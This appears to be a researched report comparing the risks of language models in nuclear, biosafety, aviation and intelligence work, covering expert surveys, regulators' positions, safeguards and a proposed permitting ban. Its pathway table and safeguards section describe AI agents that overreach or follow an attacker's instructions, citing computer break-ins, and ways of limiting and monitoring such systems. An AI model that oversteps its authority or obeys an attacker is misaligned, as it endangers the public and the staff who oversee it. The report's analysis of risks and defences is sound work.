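These results seem to rank deliberate attack well above misplaced trust, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the pathways in nuclear, biological and transport work. Their weapons category combines engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and malware. Their overreliance category covers both emotional attachment to chatbots and bad advice in an emergency, so an expert who rated it as mild may not have been thinking of control rooms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary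 of the study, groups transport and utilities with shops and warehouses in one sector.

The percentages are also hard to accept as forecasts. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures, because the outcomes are probably correlated. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The order of the top five risks is uncertain too, because their average severity ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

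### What each group worries about

"Fission for Algorithms", by the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf, puts unreliable output and a weakened safety culture first. Safety culture is the staff's habit of taking responsibility for hazards and learning from incidents. The paper bases this concern on past accidents in which people grew complacent, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Those accidents are good evidence that complacency kills, but they don't show that language models cause complacency.

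Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that other defences may weaken at the same time. The White House has ordered the NRC to reconsider the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. They acknowledge that the risk from low doses is hard to estimate, but argue that abandoning the principle would make plant designs less rigorous. An error in a model's safety analysis would then be more likely to cause harm.

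AI developers focus on misuse and loss of control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and lists nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for further research. The evidence for these priorities comes from capability tests, such as those in virology, and from the agent incidents of 2026. This focus makes sense for a developer, who can make a model refuse dangerous requests but cannot make a biosafety officer read a long document to the end.

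The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For honest mistakes, the organisation that uses the model may matter more. A university, for example, decides how much time its biosafety officer has for each application.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States emphasise human factors, explainability and security. They point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their instruments and notice when one malfunctions. Nobody can do this with a neural network, so operators might distrust its correct decisions or stop checking it. The regulators knew of no way to calculate how often an AI component would fail and had little experience of AI in nuclear safety systems, so their concerns rest mainly on decades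 of experience with people and conventional software.

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, because the second kind can change after approval. It also warns against treating AI as a person, which can obscure who is responsible for it.

Others expect existing engineering controls to contain most failures. Dan Kaszeta took this view in 2024, and the NRC's public position is close to it. Christine Saah Nazer, an NRC spokesperson, told Communications of the ACM that a plant wanting to use AI in safety-related work must either get approval or document that the AI would have minimal effect on the events in the plant's safety analysis. The best evidence for this view is the controls' past performance, such as when the containment building held at Three Mile Island. But the NRC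 had not yet received any request to use AI in regulated activities, so nobody had tried the procedure on a language model.

### The pathways compared

In the table, O marks something that has happened with a language model, T marks something researchers have measured in a test, and C marks conjecture, including inference from accidents that did not involve AI.

| Pathway | Evidence that it could start | Largest plausible outcome | Speed | Chance of catching it | Would barriers fail together? |
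|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden error in a safety case or rule | Drafting tool confused safety limits with operating ranges (O) | Large reactor release, or a toxic cloud in a town (C) | Hidden for years, then hours (C) | Poor if something is missing from the text (T) | Yes, if the same analysis shapes design, procedures and training (C) |
| Wrong advice in a reactor control room | Doctors gave up right answers after seeing wrong ones (T) | Melted core with little release (C) | Hours (C) | Good if the crew compares instruments (C) | Partly: containment does not depend on the advice (C) |
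| False intelligence report or warning | Report about a Chinese ship (O) | Nuclear war (C) | Minutes to days (C) | Officials caught one just in time (O) | Yes, if several reports repeat one source (C) |
| Underrated laboratory hazard | Leading model underrated about a third of riskier tasks (T) | Pandemic (C) | Weeks to months (C) | Poor until someone falls ill (C) | Yes, if many institutions use one model (C) |
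| Expert help for a biological attacker | Large benefit on computer tasks, no clear benefit in the laboratory (T) | Pandemic (C) | Weeks to months (C) | Lower than with a human accomplice (C) | Partly: the attacker still needs skill and materials (C) |
| Wrong instruction to an aircraft | Models dropped conditions from radio messages (T) | Collision of two full airliners (C) | Seconds to minutes (C) | Good in the air, poor on a runway (C) | Mostly not: collision avoidance works separately (C) |
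| Agent that overreaches or follows an attacker | Break-ins to computer systems (O) | Depends on what it controls, up to a melted core or worse (C) | Seconds to days (C) | OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach (O) | Yes, if the agent can reach several barriers (C) |

Every outcome in the table is conjecture, so the rows cannot be ranked by expected deaths. They do suggest that the false warning deserves more attention than safety engineers or AI developers give it. This pathway has already begun once, its worst outcome is the largest in the table, and it has no equivalent of a containment building to keep a frightened leader from acting on a bad report.

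Hidden errors are the hardest pathway to rank, because there is good evidence that models make them in drafts but almost none on how many a full review would miss.

### Human experts also fail

In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In March 2011 the only controller in the tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport fell asleep on his fourth night shift in a row, and two airliners landed without clearance.

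Alert crews can also perform badly under pressure. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 assumed that operators had a 90% chance of failing to act correctly five minutes after a very large pipe break, a 10% chance after half an hour and a 1% chance after several hours. These were rough judgements, and modern plants perform many of the earliest actions automatically. The estimates suggest that good advice would help most in the first half hour, when the crew also has the least time to check it.

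A fair comparison is between the language model and the likely alternative, which may be an exhausted controller or an unfilled post. A member of Saeri and colleagues' panel raised the same issue about a formula for kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who may miss out on transplants as a result. One could count every death the formula contributes to, or only the deaths beyond those expected under the likely alternative, an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover.

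The three regulators accept this kind of reasoning. Some nuclear workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed to a sealed box. If an AI system did the job, it might damage the box, but the regulators think that risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

How errors are distributed matters as well as how many there are. Suppose 20 plants each hire a separate team to write a safety analysis, and each team has a 2% chance of leaving a dangerous flaw. On average, 0.4 plants will have a flaw, and it is practically impossible that all 20 will. If one model instead writes the analysis for all 20, with a 1% chance of a flaw, the average falls to 0.2 plants, but there is a 1% chance that all 20 have the same flaw.

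If the flaw causes trouble at one plant first, the model may still be the better choice, because engineers can correct the other 19 as soon as they understand what happened. With separate teams, engineers who find one flaw learn little about where the others are. The model is the worse choice if a single event can hit many plants at once. A storm that blacked out a region might require more emergency pumps than the two US national depots could send.

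An outage at one data centre could also cut off every plant that reaches a model through it in the same minute, whereas the members of a human crew rarely all fall ill on the same morning.

### Safeguards and their costs

Denying a model any authority to act is the simplest defence against agents that overreach or follow an attacker's instructions. It takes more time and labour, because a person has to carry out each step. It also doesn't prevent bad advice, which the chatbot in the Chinese ship case gave without any authority to act.

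A less strict option lets the model act within limits. The three regulators suggest that conventional software could restrict an AI system's outputs, so that safety depends on the limits rather than the AI. For example, a program might accept pump speeds between 40% and 60% and reject all others. Fixed limits work only if every permitted output is safe in every state of the plant. The heater that was safe to switch on at 40 °C was dangerous at 92 °C, so some limits have to change with the plant's readings, and an engineer has to set them correctly.

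Protection systems that do not depend on the model are the best way to contain bad operating decisions. The regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can then work out most of the ways it might fail. An interlock costs money to install and test, and it sometimes stops a plant that was in no danger. It also protects only against situations its designers foresaw, which is a weakness if they relied on the same model to foresee them.

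Biosafety and intelligence work have fewer protections of this kind. High-containment laboratories have sealed rooms and filtered air, but a project goes there only if a reviewer has recognised the danger.

For hidden errors in safety cases and rules, the main defence is a separate team that studies the plant itself before reading the model's draft. Suppose that engineers list 40 hazards and a model independently lists 50, with 30 on both lists. Together they have found 60. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations, and the same formula gives:

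estimated total = 40 × 50 / 30 ≈ 67

About seven hazards are therefore probably missing from both lists. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a hazard more likely to be on the other. In practice both lists will contain the obvious hazards, so the number missing is probably higher. Two full analyses also take up much of the time that the model was supposed to save. Using a second model instead of a team is faster, but models make many of the same errors.

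Staged trials reveal problems before anyone depends on the model. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an early stage, in which specialists from across the nuclear field prepared a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. A later stage could be a shadow trial, in which the crew makes decisions without seeing the model's advice and researchers afterwards compare the decisions with the advice.

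Shadow trials are slow because the events that matter are rare. A US reactor shuts down unexpectedly less than once a year on average, so two years at one plant might include only one case. Pooling results from many plants would help, but developers often replace their models within months, so a trial could produce good evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

Incident reporting is meant to stop many organisations from repeating one model's mistake. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of errors to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA usually waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations. If one of 40 universities found that a model had underrated the danger of a microbe, a similar system could warn the other 39. It would need staff, legal protection for those who report, and a record of which version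 of the model gave the answer. Its main weakness is that it would miss errors that people don't notice.

### Current rules

The three nuclear regulators' 2024 principles are not binding. According to its disclaimer, the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator's approval of an AI system does not commit the others. The regulators recommend starting from existing standards, such as those for control rooms and software, and looking for places where AI does not fit. They also accept that AI may be very hard to justify in some applications because of the consequences of failure.

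In December 2024 the three were considering a second joint paper, according to slides published by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). The follow-up that the NRC described in November 2026 has different partners, from France and Germany, and is narrower. It covers how regulators can use language-processing tools themselves, for example to sort reports of plant events. The NRC's website now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, but the term covers the same technologies, according to the agency's *Super Intelligence* page.

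The NRC has also reviewed whether its regulations and more than 500 guides can accommodate AI. The review, published in October 2024, found them "generally sufficient" but identified 71 guides with potential gaps, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The largest group concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which the guides assume a person will do.

Most of the NRC's rules require an action to be completed but don't require a human to do it. The agency therefore doesn't have to rewrite its rulebook to accommodate AI, but many of its rules would not by themselves prevent a plant from replacing people with AI, or necessarily contain the AI's failures.

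Enforcement depends on staff as well as rules. Stephen Saunders, writing in Fierce Network, welcomes the NRC's growing research on AI but notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 posts. Licence fees cover most of the budget, so the cuts would save taxpayers little, and Saunders concludes from this that the administration wants a weaker regulator. The administration justifies the cuts by calling the NRC "outdated and overly risk-averse". The cuts would worsen the agency's staff shortage.

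The European aviation safety agency, EASA, divides AI into systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and more advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two. Neither that guidance nor the FAA's roadmap deals with officials who use a language model to write the rules.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, and the law mentions automation bias by name. They must also report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

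The Act leaves out much of the work that language models are most likely to take over. A tool that drafts a safety case is probably not a safety component, because it does not protect the plant directly. The Act entirely excludes military and national security uses, including intelligence reports like the one about the Chinese ship. Aircraft and railways fall mostly under their own safety laws.

### Should regulators ban some uses?

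AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to ban generative AI from work on nuclear plant permits. The institute relies largely on Guerra and Khlaaf's argument that models make too many mistakes and that even tiny errors in licensing can lead to catastrophe. One advantage of a ban is that it does not depend on knowing how often the models fail, which nobody can say. It would also protect reviewers from pressure to approve AI-written text before a deadline.

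The NRC is moving in the opposite direction and, Graham reports, credits AI with shortening its reviews. A complete ban would give up such time savings and a tool that can find gaps people miss.

A ban on AI use would also be difficult to enforce. An inspector cannot reliably tell whether an engineer wrote a paragraph or edited one from a chatbot, and staff might hide their use of AI. Hidden use would be worse than open use, because nobody would know which documents to recheck after an error was found.

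The case for a ban is strongest for tasks in which a reviewer cannot easily see what is missing. These include writing the first list of hazards, arguing that two barriers are independent, and deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers could still use a model to search documents, convert formats or look for objections to a finished analysis. Questioning engineers in person about the work they had to do without a model would make the ban harder to evade. A ban would slow licensing, and engineers might miss some hazards that a model would have listed unless they also used it to check their own list.

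US nuclear rules already limit which methods plants can use for certain calculations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that calculations of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well metal resists cracking) must use models based on physics. A plant therefore cannot simply replace these models with a system that has learned patterns from data, however well it scores in tests.
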